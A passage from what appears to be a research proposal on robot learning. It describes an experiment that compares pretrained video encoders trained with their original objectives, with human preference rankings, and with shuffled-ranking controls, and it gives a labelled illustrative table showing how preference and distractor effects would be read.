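R3M, VIP, LIV, TCN and an ImageNet encoder would start from their pretrained weights and train further on the same pool of videos. Starting from scratch would be a poor control, because in Ma and colleagues' experiments the robot failed every attempt when VIP was trained only on about 20 demonstrations per task. TCN's single-view version could train on the existing pool, but its multi-view version would also need a second camera's recording of each scene. R3M and LIV would need captions that describe the task without revealing the preference. VIP could also use the failed runs, because it treats the last frame of any clip as a goal.

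Each encoder would then have three versions, one trained on the pool with its original objective, one trained on a person's rankings of the same videos, as in RAPL, and one trained on randomly shuffled copies of those rankings. If shuffled rankings help as much as real ones, the person's preferences aren't the cause of the improvement. Every version should be tested with both a goal-distance reward and an optimal transport reward, so that neither formula favours the encoders trained for it.

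Each of the four conditions gives a gap between the version with real rankings and the version with the original objective. The numbers here are invented to show how to read them.

| | Matching scene | Changed scene |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Progress and grouping | 0.45 | 0.70 |

In this example, the preference adds 0.40 to the gap when the scenes match, and the distractors add 0.20 when only progress counts. Together they add 0.65, which is 0.05 more than the sum of their separate effects. The self-supervised encoders' main weakness would then be that they lack information about what the person wants, and distractors would be a smaller, mostly separate problem. If the top right number were the large one, distractors would be the main cause of the gap.

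The distractors in the training pool need to be chosen just as carefully, because an encoder can't learn from rankings to ignore a colour that never varies. Running the whole test twice, once with colours and lighting that vary at random across the pool and once with them fixed, would show how much of any robustness comes from the rankings and how much from the variety of the videos. The last step would be to train robots on each reward, with the simulator's true state as the policy's input, and count how often they do what the person wanted.
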